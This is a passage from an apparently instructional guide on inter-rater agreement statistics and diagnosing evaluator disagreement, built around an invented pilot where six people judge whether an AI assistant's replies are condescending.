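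In the invented case, all six evaluators read the same 100 replies, each printed under the user's message, and answer one question: is this reply condescending to this user? The manager hides which model wrote each reply and shuffles the order separately for each evaluator, so that tiredness doesn't affect the same replies for everyone. She takes only one reply from each conversation, because replies to the same person tend to be alike and counting them as independent evidence would overstate the precision of the result. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate this problem with a study in which two veterinary specialists examined dogs' eyes, since a dog's two eyes also tend to be alike. Kowalska and colleagues also favour announcing the analysis in advance, because a researcher could otherwise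 report only the eye with the better result. The manager likewise chooses her measure of agreement before the verdicts come in, so that she can't pick whichever gives the best result.

### Choosing the replies and the evaluators

The number of replies a pilot needs depends on how precisely the team wants to measure agreement. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed the scores that reviewers gave to grant applications at two American bodies. They measured the reliability of a single reviewer by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. With 72 applications the estimate was .37, with a plausible range of .22 to .52. With 2,076 applications it was .34, and the range narrowed to .31 to .37. The precision of a 100-reply pilot will be closer to that of the smaller sample. Thirty replies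 would be enough to reveal an evaluator who labels half of them condescending, but too few to estimate a coefficient precisely.

Everyone who will later judge live replies should take part in the pilot. With only two evaluators, a manager can see that they disagree but not whose ratings are unusual. Small panels also make reliability harder to estimate. Erosheva and colleagues show that with two or three reviewers per application, the usual estimate of reliability can be exactly zero when the true value is higher, and that this is due more to the shortage of reviewers than to the number of applications.

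Extra evaluators also make the average verdict steadier. If one evaluator's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *n* evaluators is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A reliability of .37 for one evaluator becomes .64 for three, and by the same formula it would be .78 for six. A team should therefore say whether its figure describes one evaluator or the whole panel, since the panel's figure will be higher even though no individual has become more reliable.

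The replies should range from clearly considerate to clearly condescending. If one live reply in ten is condescending, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten, which gives very little evidence of whether evaluators can recognise condescension. The manager can instead sort a larger pool roughly by eye and pick equal numbers of replies that look fine, that look condescending and that she is unsure about, without telling the evaluators the proportions. The resulting coefficient measures agreement on this mixture, not on the company's ordinary traffic.

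### Four measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of replies on which two evaluators give the same verdict. With six evaluators, the manager can average over the 15 possible pairs. A reply on which they split five to one has ten agreeing pairs, or .67, and one on which they split three to three still has six, or .40. Percentage agreement is easy to understand and belongs in any report. Its weakness is that evaluators who never read the replies would also agree some of the time.

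*Cohen's κ* (kappa) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two evaluators with the agreement to expect if each had handed out verdicts at random but at her own usual rate:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes two extensions. Fleiss's κ handles more than two evaluators, as long as every reply gets the same number of verdicts. Weighted κ is for ordered categories, such as "not at all", "slightly" and "very" condescending, and counts verdicts in nearby categories as partial agreement.

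*Krippendorff's α* (alpha) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement in Krippendorff's α is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings. The analyst chooses how to measure that difference. Categorical verdicts either match or don't, while the difference between two scores can be the squared gap between them. α works with any number of evaluators, even if they skip some items, so it is convenient when a team is too busy for everyone to judge every item.

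The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, suits numerical scores. James explains that ICC(2,1) treats the evaluators as a sample from a larger pool and is lower when one evaluator scores everything higher than another. ICC(3,1) treats them as the only evaluators of interest and ignores such steady differences. If the second number is *k* instead of 1, the ICC applies to the average score of *k* evaluators. A company that will send each live reply to whichever evaluator is free should use ICC(2,1), because whether a reply passes may depend on who reads it.

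| Measure | Suits | Evaluators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's κ | Categories; ordered ones if weighted | Two (Fleiss's κ for more) | Hard to compare across samples with different proportions of each verdict |
| Krippendorff's α | Categories, ordered categories or scores | Any number, with gaps allowed | Falls when the items are much alike |
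| Intraclass correlation | Scores | Two or more | Falls when the items are much alike; versions differ in what they count as disagreement |

### The same agreement with a different κ

Suppose two of the six evaluators, A and B, judge 100 replies drawn at random from the assistant's traffic. In a second round, they judge 100 replies that the manager picked for balance. All the numbers are invented.

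| | Random replies | Balanced replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both say condescending | 10 | 40 |
| Both say not condescending | 70 | 40 |
| Only A says condescending | 15 | 10 |
| Only B says condescending | 5 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | .80 | .80 |
| Chance agreement | .675 | .50 |
| κ | .38 | .60 |

A and B agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 random replies, so observed agreement is .80. A calls 25 replies condescending and B calls 15. If each had labeled replies at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "condescending" with probability .25 × .15 = .0375 and on "not" with probability .75 × .85 = .6375. Chance agreement is the sum, .675. Then κ = (.80 − .675) / (1 − .675) = .125 / .325, or about .38.

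Among the balanced replies, each evaluator calls 50 condescending, so chance agreement is .5 × .5 + .5 × .5 = .50. Observed agreement is again .80, but κ = .30 / .50 = .60.

The two κ values differ because chance leaves less room for further agreement among the random replies. Both evaluators nearly always say "not condescending" there, so chance alone would make them agree on 67.5 per cent of replies, and they achieved 12.5 of the remaining 32.5 points. With balanced replies, chance would make them agree on only 50 per cent, and they achieved 30 of the remaining 50 points. Any further disagreement also lowers κ more among the random replies, because κ divides it by a smaller number.

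Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and the effect can be much larger. In the veterinary study, the two specialists decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 per cent, but nearly all of these were passes, and κ was .18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the agreed verdicts were about half passes and half fails. They left the seven disagreements unchanged, and κ rose to .77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a case where observed agreement is high but κ is negative, because all the agreement is on one verdict. In simulations reported in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect starts once one verdict makes up more than 60 per cent of cases. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the same thing can happen with larger panels, and advises checking each category's contribution separately.

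κ can be high even when verdicts are skewed. The same specialists examined 58 right eyes and disagreed about only one. About nine in ten eyes passed, yet κ was .91.

Several alternatives avoid the drop. The simplest is to double the observed agreement and subtract 1, which gives .60 for both of the invented rounds. Another is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, its estimate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of replies called condescending. For the random replies *p* is .20, so chance agreement is .32 and AC1 is (.80 − .32) / .68 = .71. For the balanced replies AC1 is .60, the same as κ. Agreement between A and B is therefore higher on the random replies than on the balanced ones when measured by AC1, but much lower when measured by κ. In the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1 also stayed consistent with the observed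 agreement however common one verdict was.

The low κ reflects a real problem, and reporting only a figure that corrects for it would hide that problem. Of the 30 random replies that at least one evaluator called condescending, they agreed on only 10. Among the balanced replies, they agreed on 40 out of 60. If the company's purpose is to catch condescension, A and B are poor at it in ordinary traffic, where most of their agreement consists of passing replies that nobody would have questioned. A good way to show this is to report agreement separately for each verdict, as Kowalska and colleagues suggest. For "condescending", agreement is twice the number of joint verdicts divided by the total number of times the two evaluators used the word. That gives 20 / 40 = .50 for the random replies and 80 / 100 = .80 for the balanced ones. For "not condescending", the figures are .88 and .80.

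The choice of measure can decide the conclusion, as a study of university marking shows. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors graded each of 55 students' research proposals on 36 criteria, and each of 110 student reviews on 24. Percentage agreement, with partial credit for near misses, averaged .79 for the proposals and .89 for the reviews, while α was .20 and .13. On several criteria, over 90 per cent of the marks had the same value, and Zyska and colleagues consider the percentage more informative there. This seems too generous, because two instructors who each gave a pass nine times in ten at random, without reading anything, would agree 82 per cent of the time. For the criteria about a proposal's metadata, percentage agreement was .83 and α was .00, so the instructors agreed no more than chance would predict. That may be because nearly every student got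 those details right, in which case the marks are almost no evidence of whether the instructors could have spotted a mistake.

Even the balanced κ of .60 is imprecise. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .44 to .76, and about .17 to .60 for the random replies. Halving the width would take four times as many replies. Judgements from all six evaluators narrow the interval somewhat, but not as much as new replies would, since all 15 pairs judge the same 100 replies.

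### Items that are too much alike

Scores have a similar problem when the items are too close in quality. The intraclass correlation is the items' share of the total variance, so it depends on how much the items differ. Suppose that six evaluators score replies from 1 to 5, and that their disagreements add a variance of 0.5. If the replies vary with a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 1 / 1.5 = .67. If the manager picks only middling replies, with a variance of 0.1, it drops to 0.1 / 0.6 = .17, even though the evaluators disagree no more than before.

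*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) reports what looks like a real example. At a German university, medical students practised counselling an actor who played the vaccine-hesitant parent of a three-month-old baby. Four experienced assessors divided the recordings among themselves and gave each student an overall rating from 1 to 5. To check their calibration, all four rated the same five conversations and two of them rated a sixth, which gives 31 pairs of ratings. The ratings were identical in 42 per cent of pairs and at most one point apart in 94 per cent. Yet α was .24, which means that the disagreement was 76 per cent as large as it would have been if the ratings had been shuffled among the conversations.

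Hallmen and André attribute the low α to the narrow range of those six conversations. A second set of ratings from the same study supports this explanation. Four school counselling experts each rated the same 24 practice conversations between trainee teachers and parents. Their ratings were identical in 47 per cent of pairs and within a point in 97 per cent, hardly closer than the medical assessors' ratings. But their α was .52 and their ICC(2,1) was .53, rising to .82 for the average of all four experts' ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the experts and the question were different, and six conversations are too few to estimate α precisely. Still, a manager who saw only the α of .24 might have sent four competent assessors for retraining when she needed a sample that included some better and some worse conversations.

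Researchers studying grant review made the same mistake. They asked reviewers to score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded, found a reliability of zero, and concluded that the reviewers did not agree. Others cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. In reply, Erosheva and colleagues started with 2,076 applications of all qualities, for which reliability was .34, and removed the weakest step by step. The estimate fell to zero when they kept fewer than about 70 per cent of the applications. They recommend against estimating reliability from such a restricted range of quality.

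Their demonstration probably exaggerates the fall, because they ranked the applications by the same scores whose reliability they were estimating. And there is a case for the original study. If an agency can fund only a fifth of its applicants, it matters a great deal whether reviewers can tell the best fifth from the next, even if they would all reject the worst. The same is true of a company choosing between two good versions of an assistant. A low coefficient on a narrow range says little about whether evaluators understand condescension, but it is a fair warning that they cannot be relied on, one at a time, for fine distinctions within that range. A pilot should therefore cover the whole scale to test the evaluators, and the team should look separately at the part of the scale where its decision lies. (Asking evaluators to compare replies instead of scoring them changes what reliability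 means, and the choice between those methods needs its own evidence.)

### Severity and order

Two evaluators can disagree because one is stricter or because they rank the replies differently. A team can measure and correct for a steady difference in strictness, but evaluators who rank the replies differently may not be judging the same quality.

Two evaluators can rank replies identically without ever giving the same score. Suppose A scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for condescension, and B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Exact agreement is zero, but the correlation between their scores is 1. ICC(3,1), which ignores the constant one-point difference, is also 1, while ICC(2,1), which includes it, is .77. For this reason, James warns against reading a correlation as a measure of agreement.

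For yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluators' totals can suggest how much of their disagreement comes from a difference in severity. Among the random replies, A said "condescending" 25 times and B 15 times. If they had ranked the replies identically and differed only in how condescending a reply had to be to get that verdict, they would have disagreed on 10 replies. They disagreed on 20, so severity can account for at most half. With those totals, the highest κ they could have reached was .69. Among the balanced replies, each said "condescending" 50 times, so a difference in overall severity explains none of the 20 disagreements. The balanced round therefore contains more disagreement about which replies are condescending, even though its κ is better.

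With six evaluators and a scale of several points, such sums become unwieldy, and a statistical model can separate the components. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out the *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from a tradition of educational and psychological testing. It gives the odds that an evaluator picks a category over the one just below it, for example "very condescending" over "slightly condescending":

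log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ (theta) is how condescending the reply is. A higher θ makes the higher category more likely.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question. If evaluators also had to say whether a reply was humiliating, fewer replies would earn a "yes", and that question would have a higher δ than the one about condescension.
- α is the evaluator's severity, and has nothing to do with Krippendorff's α. The higher it is, the more it takes for her to pick the higher category.
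- τ (tau) is the threshold between the two neighbouring categories, since the step from "slightly" to "very" may be larger than the step from "not at all" to "slightly".

An evaluator with a high severity, α, tends to give lower ratings, which is strict only if the higher categories on the scale are better. A teacher with a high α is therefore a strict marker, but an evaluator with a high α on a scale of condescension, where the higher categories are worse, lets more replies pass.

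If a reply has θ = 1, and δ and τ are both 0, the log odds for an evaluator with α = 0 are 1. Log odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), which here is .73. For an evaluator with α = 1.5, the log odds are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the probability is .38. The first evaluator will probably call the reply condescending and the second probably won't, although by assumption they see the same degree of condescension in it. They will disagree on 56 per cent of such replies, compared with 39 per cent for two evaluators who both have α = 0.

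The same difference in severity hardly matters for clear cases. If θ is 4, the probabilities are .98 and .92, and if θ is −3, they are .05 and .01. If a pilot contains only easy replies, a difference in severity will therefore not show up until the evaluators reach borderline ones.

A computer program estimates all the terms together from the ratings, and it needs some overlap in what evaluators judge. Without it, the program could not distinguish a strict evaluator from one who received a bad batch. In a pilot where everyone judges everything, the overlap is complete. Sachdeva and Boudol work with a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. Each person could have rated only a small part of the collection. The thresholds also helped to diagnose a problem with the rating form. The question about genocide originally had five answers,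 but people did not use them in a consistent order, so the researchers who built the collection reduced them to two.

The model assumes that an evaluator is equally severe on every reply. That isn't true of the seventy-four-year-old evaluator, who differs from her colleagues only over the question about a younger helper. The model would give her a slightly lower α than the others and predict her verdicts on those replies badly. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat such a misfit as a finding about the evaluator, the replies or the question, rather than a reason to make the model more flexible until the misfit disappears. The manager can use the misfit to find the replies she should look at, but it can't explain what the evaluator saw in them.

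### Cut-offs and correctness

Managers who want to know what κ is good enough can consult several tables, but the tables can label the same value differently. On the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, a κ from .21 to .40 is "fair" and one from .41 to .60 is "moderate". In Cicchetti's guidelines for psychological tests, which Erosheva and colleagues cite, anything below .40 is "poor" and .60 to .74 is "good". Depending on the table, the κ for the balanced replies is therefore moderate or good, and the κ for the random replies is fair or poor. A and B agreed on 80 per cent of the replies both times, so they could meet a fixed cut-off one week and miss it the next because the manager had chosen different replies. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and Erosheva and colleagues describe Cicchetti's as rules of thumb.

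James reports a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with replication, which means comparing the result with what another group of evaluators gets on the same items. A company with six evaluators can do a small version of this by comparing two panels of three under each of the ten possible splits. If both panels would release the same version of the assistant under every split, the evaluators' agreement is probably sufficient for that decision, even if κ is modest. It is not sufficient if the decision often changes with the split, regardless of κ's label in the table. This check uses the decision the company has to make, but panels drawn from the same six people will share any habits those six have in common.

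Those shared habits limit what any measure in a pilot can show. As Kowalska and colleagues point out, a high κ can mean that both examiners are accurate or that both are making the same mistake, such as misreading the guidelines. A low κ can mean that both are inaccurate or that only one is. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models used as raters can agree closely even on a rating scale whose points are out of order. If the manager dropped the seventy-four-year-old from the panel, every coefficient would probably rise, but the company would know less about how older users react to its replies.

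Latent class models, which Kowalska and colleagues mention, estimate accuracy without a known right answer by inferring each case's true status from the pattern of verdicts. But in their basic form they assume that evaluators make mistakes independently, so they help least when all the evaluators share a blind spot. The manager can detect a shared blind spot only with replies whose fault she has established in some other way, such as good replies to which she has added a sentence that bereaved readers found condescending. If all six evaluators pass ten of these, their percentage agreement on them is 100 per cent even though every verdict is wrong.

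## Finding out why evaluators differ

In the invented pilot, evaluators A and B disagreed about 20 of the 100 balanced replies. A coefficient shows how much they disagreed, but the manager has to know why before she can reduce the disagreement. If she retrains B because of a reply that neither evaluator had enough information to judge, the next two evaluators will disagree about it too.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers made this mistake. They often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators, who were then not paid for it. Disagreement on that scale more likely means that the instructions or the items are unclear,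 and replacing the annotators would not fix that.

### Sorting the disagreements

The manager gathers every reply the six evaluators disagreed on. She asks each evaluator for a one-sentence reason, without revealing what the others said, and looks for signs of five causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The evaluator reverses her own verdict when she sees the reply again | Correct the verdict; shorten sessions or retrain if slips are frequent |
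| Missing context | Evaluators are individually unsure, or their reasons assume different facts about the user | Show more of the conversation; set the reply aside if there is no more |
| A question read in two ways | Evaluators are sure, but their reasons answer different questions | Reword the question and ask again |
| A difference in severity | One evaluator says "condescending" more often, on borderline replies of every kind | Agree where the line falls, or adjust for her severity statistically |
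| A difference in standard | Evaluators are sure and repeat their verdicts later, and the disputes concern a recognisable kind of reply | Discuss the disputed replies, decide whose standard applies and record the dissent |

She checks for a difference in standard last, because a slip or a missing fact can look exactly like one.

To find slips, she has the evaluators judge the disputed replies again a few weeks later, mixed with undisputed ones so they can't tell which are which. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that Abercrombie and colleagues found annotators contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Suppose A and B held the same view of condescension, but each changed her answer on a quarter of the replies when asked twice. They would also differ from each other on about a quarter, because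 B's answers would be as close to A's as A's own second answers. In the pilot they differed on only a fifth, so the manager can't conclude that they have different standards until she knows how often each contradicts herself.

Few teams check whether an evaluator gives the same verdict on the same output twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of over 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported such a check. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two rounds. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an evaluator's understanding of a concept changes as she works, so if she reverses a verdict, she may have learned something since the first round.

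In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators instead reviewed their reasons. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label. They then checked their own labels and explanations and one another's. Each pair kept an average of 1.50 different labels when people judged their own, and 1.28 when their colleagues judged them. Complete agreement would have given 1, so some disagreement remained after each check. Of the 153 "neither" labels that failed, 92 were rejected only by colleagues. Some of these must have been mistakes that the original annotators couldn't see, but a colleague's rejection may also just repeat the original disagreement. It is safer for the manager to count a verdict as a slip only when the evaluator who gave it withdraws it.

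If the evaluators stand by their verdicts, they may have understood the question differently. When asked whether a reply is condescending to this user, one evaluator may consider whether the assistant takes a superior tone, and another whether the user would feel talked down to. For the reply to the retired nurse who asked for a telling-off, the first would answer "yes" and the second "no", although they might agree about both the tone and the nurse's reaction. In a simpler example from Khurana and colleagues, annotators can label Berlin as a place or as an organisation in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", until the instructions cover city names that stand for governments. A task can also seem subjective only because its instructions leave annotators to guess what a writer intended. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) argues this about judging whether a text states a mandatory requirement.

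The text can have two readings too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested how far this explains disagreement, using a collection of ambiguous sentence pairs called AmbiEnt. They asked nine crowd workers how each pair was related. Given "John and Anna are married", four of the nine said that it contradicted "John and Anna are not a couple" and five said that it neither implied nor contradicted it. When Liu and colleagues changed the first sentence to specify that John and Anna were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. Across the ambiguous examples, Fleiss's κ rose from .12 to .67 once the sentences spelled out one reading. Most workers also recognised the reading they had not used, because they marked 96.7 per cent of the correct rewrites as possible interpretations. (They were generous, and accepted 46.7 per cent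 of the decoys as well.)

An evaluation team should expect a smaller improvement. Liu and colleagues used sentences that linguists had already identified as ambiguous, and once the intended meaning is clear, the answer follows almost by logic. When a user writes "I can't face all this paperwork", the manager can establish whether he was asking for less of it at a time or complaining about the bank, but evaluators must still judge whether the reply talks down to him. The improvement also depends on resolving the ambiguity that divided people, which Röttger and colleagues' short definition of hate speech did not do.

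That leaves severity and standard. The manager can compare the evaluators' totals, or their estimated severities from the many-facet Rasch model, and then look at which evaluators sided with each other. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some annotators were persistently stricter than others when reviewing colleagues' labels, and that certain annotators consistently sided with or against one another. These patterns accounted for more of the disagreement than item difficulty did. People can also favour particular categories. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that in the *VariErr NLI* data, one annotator chose "neither" more than anyone else and another chose "contradiction" most, while κ between pairs of annotators ranged from .31 to .41.

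A single number for each evaluator can correct for severity, but not for a difference in standard like the seventy-four-year-old evaluator's.

### Asking for a range instead of a score

A single verdict doesn't show whether the evaluator was sure of it. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) therefore asked people for a range of acceptable scores, and used the ranges in a five-step workflow to decide what to do with each item.

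1. Each evaluator moves a slider to mark the lowest score she would accept for the item, and then the highest. Five items with existing ratings are spaced along the scale for comparison.
2. The team calculates an *ambiguity score*, which is the average width of the ranges.
3. It calculates a *disagreement score*, which is higher when the ranges overlap less than chance would predict.
4. If an item's ambiguity score is above a threshold, the team looks for more context. If its disagreement score is above a threshold, a new group judges the item, discusses it and writes a guideline for similar cases.
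5. Evaluators judge again with the added context or guidelines, and the team repeats the process until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

On a scale from 0 to 1, let evaluator *i*'s range run from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, and let *n* be the number of evaluators. Then:

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

disagreement = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [overlap(*i*, *j*) − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)]

Here overlap(*i*, *j*) is the fraction of *i*'s range that *j*'s range covers. Wide ranges overlap easily, so Chen and Zhang subtract the width of *j*'s range, which is the overlap expected if *j* had placed it at random. A negative disagreement score means the evaluators agree more than they would by chance.

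Two invented replies show how the scores differ. In one, a user asks how to register a death, and the assistant explains what a registrar is in very short sentences. This would be considerate to a nineteen-year-old who has never dealt with an official, but condescending to a solicitor. The pilot showed evaluators only the user's latest message, so they can't tell which kind of user is asking, and all six accept any score from .1 to .8. The ambiguity score is .7. Each evaluator's range is fully covered by each of her five colleagues' ranges, which contributes 5 × (1 − .7) = 1.5, so the disagreement score is −1.5. The manager should show the evaluators the rest of the conversation.

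In the other, a woman of seventy-one writes that she has sorted out her late husband's pension and asks what to do next. The reply begins, "Well done, that was very brave of you." Each evaluator gives a range only .1 wide, and no two ranges overlap. One evaluator who finds the praise warm chooses 0 to .1, and another who thinks it sounds like praise for a small child chooses .85 to .95. The ambiguity score is .1. Each evaluator's sum is 5 × (0 − .1) = −.5, so the disagreement score is .5. The evaluators have all the information they need, so more context would not help, and they need to discuss the reply.

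With a small panel, the formula can miss a split into two groups. Suppose three evaluators had put the "well done" reply at .1 to .2 and the other three at .7 to .8. Each would match two colleagues exactly and miss three, which gives 2 × .9 − 3 × .1 = 1.5 and a disagreement score of −1.5, the same as for the registrar reply, on which nobody disagreed. Matches count for much more than misses here because narrow ranges rarely coincide by chance. The manager should therefore plot the ranges as well as calculate the scores.

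Chen and Zhang tested the workflow on two 50-item tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and rating the toxicity of comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. For context, they added sentences that used the words in the first task, and the comment being replied to in the second. To address disagreements, 40 crowd workers discussed items and wrote guidelines, which were then included in the instructions for a different group of raters. The test of deliberation therefore measured how written guidelines affected people who had not taken part in the discussions.

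| Change from the first round | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, after adding context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, after adding guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement over all items, after adding context to all | +2.06% | +3.54% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again. That drift can't easily explain the whole result, because it should have appeared with both context and guidelines. Instead, only context significantly reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement in the most disputed ones. With so few items, though, the comparison is rough.

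Disagreement rose when every item got context, but the rise did not reach Chen and Zhang's threshold for statistical significance on either task. Context could still plausibly increase disagreement, because people who are surer of their own answers may disagree more with each other. Context can also add uncertainty. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when the example sentence was about a river bank. Guidelines had a clearer drawback, because they significantly increased ambiguity for the most disputed word pairs.

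Chen and Zhang then simulated the full sorting procedure. They used the ratings with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, the ratings with guidelines for the most disputed tenth of the rest, and the original ratings for all other items. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell on both tasks, but not by a statistically significant amount. The procedure changed the ratings of at most a fifth of the items, so an effect on the overall average would have been hard to detect. The experiment gives a team good reason to try matching the remedy to the cause, but it doesn't show that doing so reduces uncertainty overall.

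One guideline from the discussions was "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." It could help someone rate toxicity, but it wouldn't help the six evaluators, who disagree about which statements are condescending.

### When different answers are compatible

Some disagreements disappear when people compare their answers. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked annotators what Reddit comments implied, with separate questions such as whom a comment was about and whether it was negative. Three annotators then reviewed their answers for 47 English comments while looking at each other's, corrected their mistakes and classified each disagreement.

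Besides *error*, the main classes of disagreement were *orthogonal*, where the answers differed but were all correct, and *subjective*, where annotators kept their own interpretation but accepted the others' as valid. As an example of the orthogonal class, a comment about the earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had come to harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, so annotators who recorded different implications did not really disagree.

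The annotators originally gave identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. For any question, at most 9 per cent of the comments had a disagreement that fit none of the classes, usually because one annotator rejected another's interpretation altogether.

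These figures probably overstate the agreement. Schouten and colleagues chose the 47 comments from a set of 499 because the annotators had already agreed on the first four questions. The annotators were also classifying their own disagreements, and it is more comfortable to call a colleague's answer compatible than wrong. Agreement on what appear to be all the answers about a comment, taken together, rose only from 4 to 43 per cent.

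Evaluators who answer the pilot's yes-or-no question differently can't both be right, because a reply can't be both condescending and not condescending to the same user. But their reasons are often orthogonal. If A objects to a pet name and B to missing information, both can be right. If the manager's form let evaluators choose only one fault, it would create a disagreement between A and B.

### Three views of why assessors vary

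Medical educators face the same problem when supervising doctors watch the same trainee with a patient and give different ratings. *Seeing the 'black box' differently* (Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues, 2014) describes three views of why the ratings differ, which lead to different advice.

On the view that assessors are *trainable*, they differ because they don't know the criteria or don't apply them correctly. Many judge by their own practice, which may be poor, and some inflate ratings to avoid an awkward conversation with the trainee. The advice is to train assessors to use a shared frame of reference and to notice when they are inferring something they did not observe. *Teaching raters to see* adds that this skill does not develop from exposure to a rubric alone.

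Researchers who see assessors as *fallible* think training helps comparatively little because human attention and memory are limited. For example, assessors rate a middling performance lower after a good one and higher after a poor one, and may not realise it. A longer checklist could make matters worse by giving them more to keep in mind. These researchers try to counteract particular biases, or to replace judgement with measurement where they can. The manager guarded against such a bias when she shuffled the replies separately for each evaluator. The shuffling also lets her check whether verdicts depend on the preceding reply.

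Another view is that assessors are *meaningfully idiosyncratic*: experienced people notice different things that matter, and their conflicting ratings may all be legitimate. Proponents advise avoiding checklists, asking for written comments, and adding assessors until no new interpretations appear. This preserves interpretations that recur among a minority of assessors, which an average would hide.

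The trainable and fallible views both assume that each performance has one true standard, so they treat all variation as error. Gingerich and colleagues suggest matching the view to the task rather than deciding which view is right. Inserting a central venous catheter has a well-established correct procedure, so assessors should agree about it. Breaking bad news has guidelines too, but what suits one patient may be wrong for another, so assessors can differ more, though not without limit. This proposal is based on a selective review of research, and Gingerich and colleagues did not test whether it improves assessment.

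Replying to bereaved people is much closer to breaking bad news than to inserting a catheter. Still, Gingerich and colleagues accept that expert reasoning can be flawed, so an unusual verdict isn't always legitimate. But if the seventy-four-year-old evaluator sees the whole conversation a few weeks later and again finds the question about a younger helper condescending, the manager can rule out a slip and missing context. She should then ask several more people of that age before concluding that the objection is peculiar to one evaluator.

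## Choosing between scores, benchmark scales and pairs

Some of the disagreement between evaluators comes from the form of the question. A yes-or-no question like the pilot's can turn a small difference in severity into opposite verdicts. Suppose the company in the invented case now wants to know whether a new version of its assistant is less condescending than the old one. The manager has 60 replies, 30 from each version, and the same six evaluators. She needs to know how condescending each reply is, and she could ask the evaluators in four ways.

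### Four ways to ask

An *analytic rubric*, the format Sadler criticised, has a separate score for each stated feature, such as tone or pace, and a formula to combine the scores. Everyone scores the same features and the formula fixes the weights, so evaluators can no longer differ because one cares mostly about pet names and another about missing information. Some can still interpret a feature differently or score it more strictly than others.

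A *free holistic score* is one number for the whole reply, say from 1 to 5. It can reflect faults nobody thought to list, but it removes none of the variation between evaluators, because each one decides what to notice, how much it matters and what a 3 means.

With a *benchmark scale*, the evaluator also gives one number, but reference examples mark points on the scale. She decides whether a new reply is more or less condescending than the example at 3 and, if it is more condescending, how close it comes to the example at 4. This reduces differences in what evaluators mean by each number but doesn't eliminate them, since an evaluator can still avoid the ends of the scale or require a lot before moving up a point.

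In a *paired choice*, the evaluator sees two replies and says which is more condescending. She gives no numbers, so her choices can't reflect a personal way of using them. Severity also drops out. The many-facet Rasch model subtracts an evaluator's severity, α, from a reply's degree of condescension, θ. When she compares replies *i* and *j*, the same α applies to both:

(θᵢ − α) − (θⱼ − α) = θᵢ − θⱼ

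A strict evaluator and a lenient one who perceive the same degree of condescension in each reply should therefore make the same choice. But comparing pairs does not remove a difference in standard. If one of the two replies asks about a younger helper, the seventy-four-year-old evaluator may pick it as the more condescending while her colleagues pick the other.

*Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) compared the three scoring formats on texts by upper-elementary pupils. The benchmark scores largely agreed with the holistic and analytic ones, but they varied less between raters and depended less on the writing task. One benchmark scale also worked for different tasks, at least when the texts belonged to the same genre. A scale made from replies to bereaved users might therefore work for other questions from bereaved users, but the manager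 shouldn't assume that it would work for refund complaints.

### Rubrics and overall scores for AI outputs

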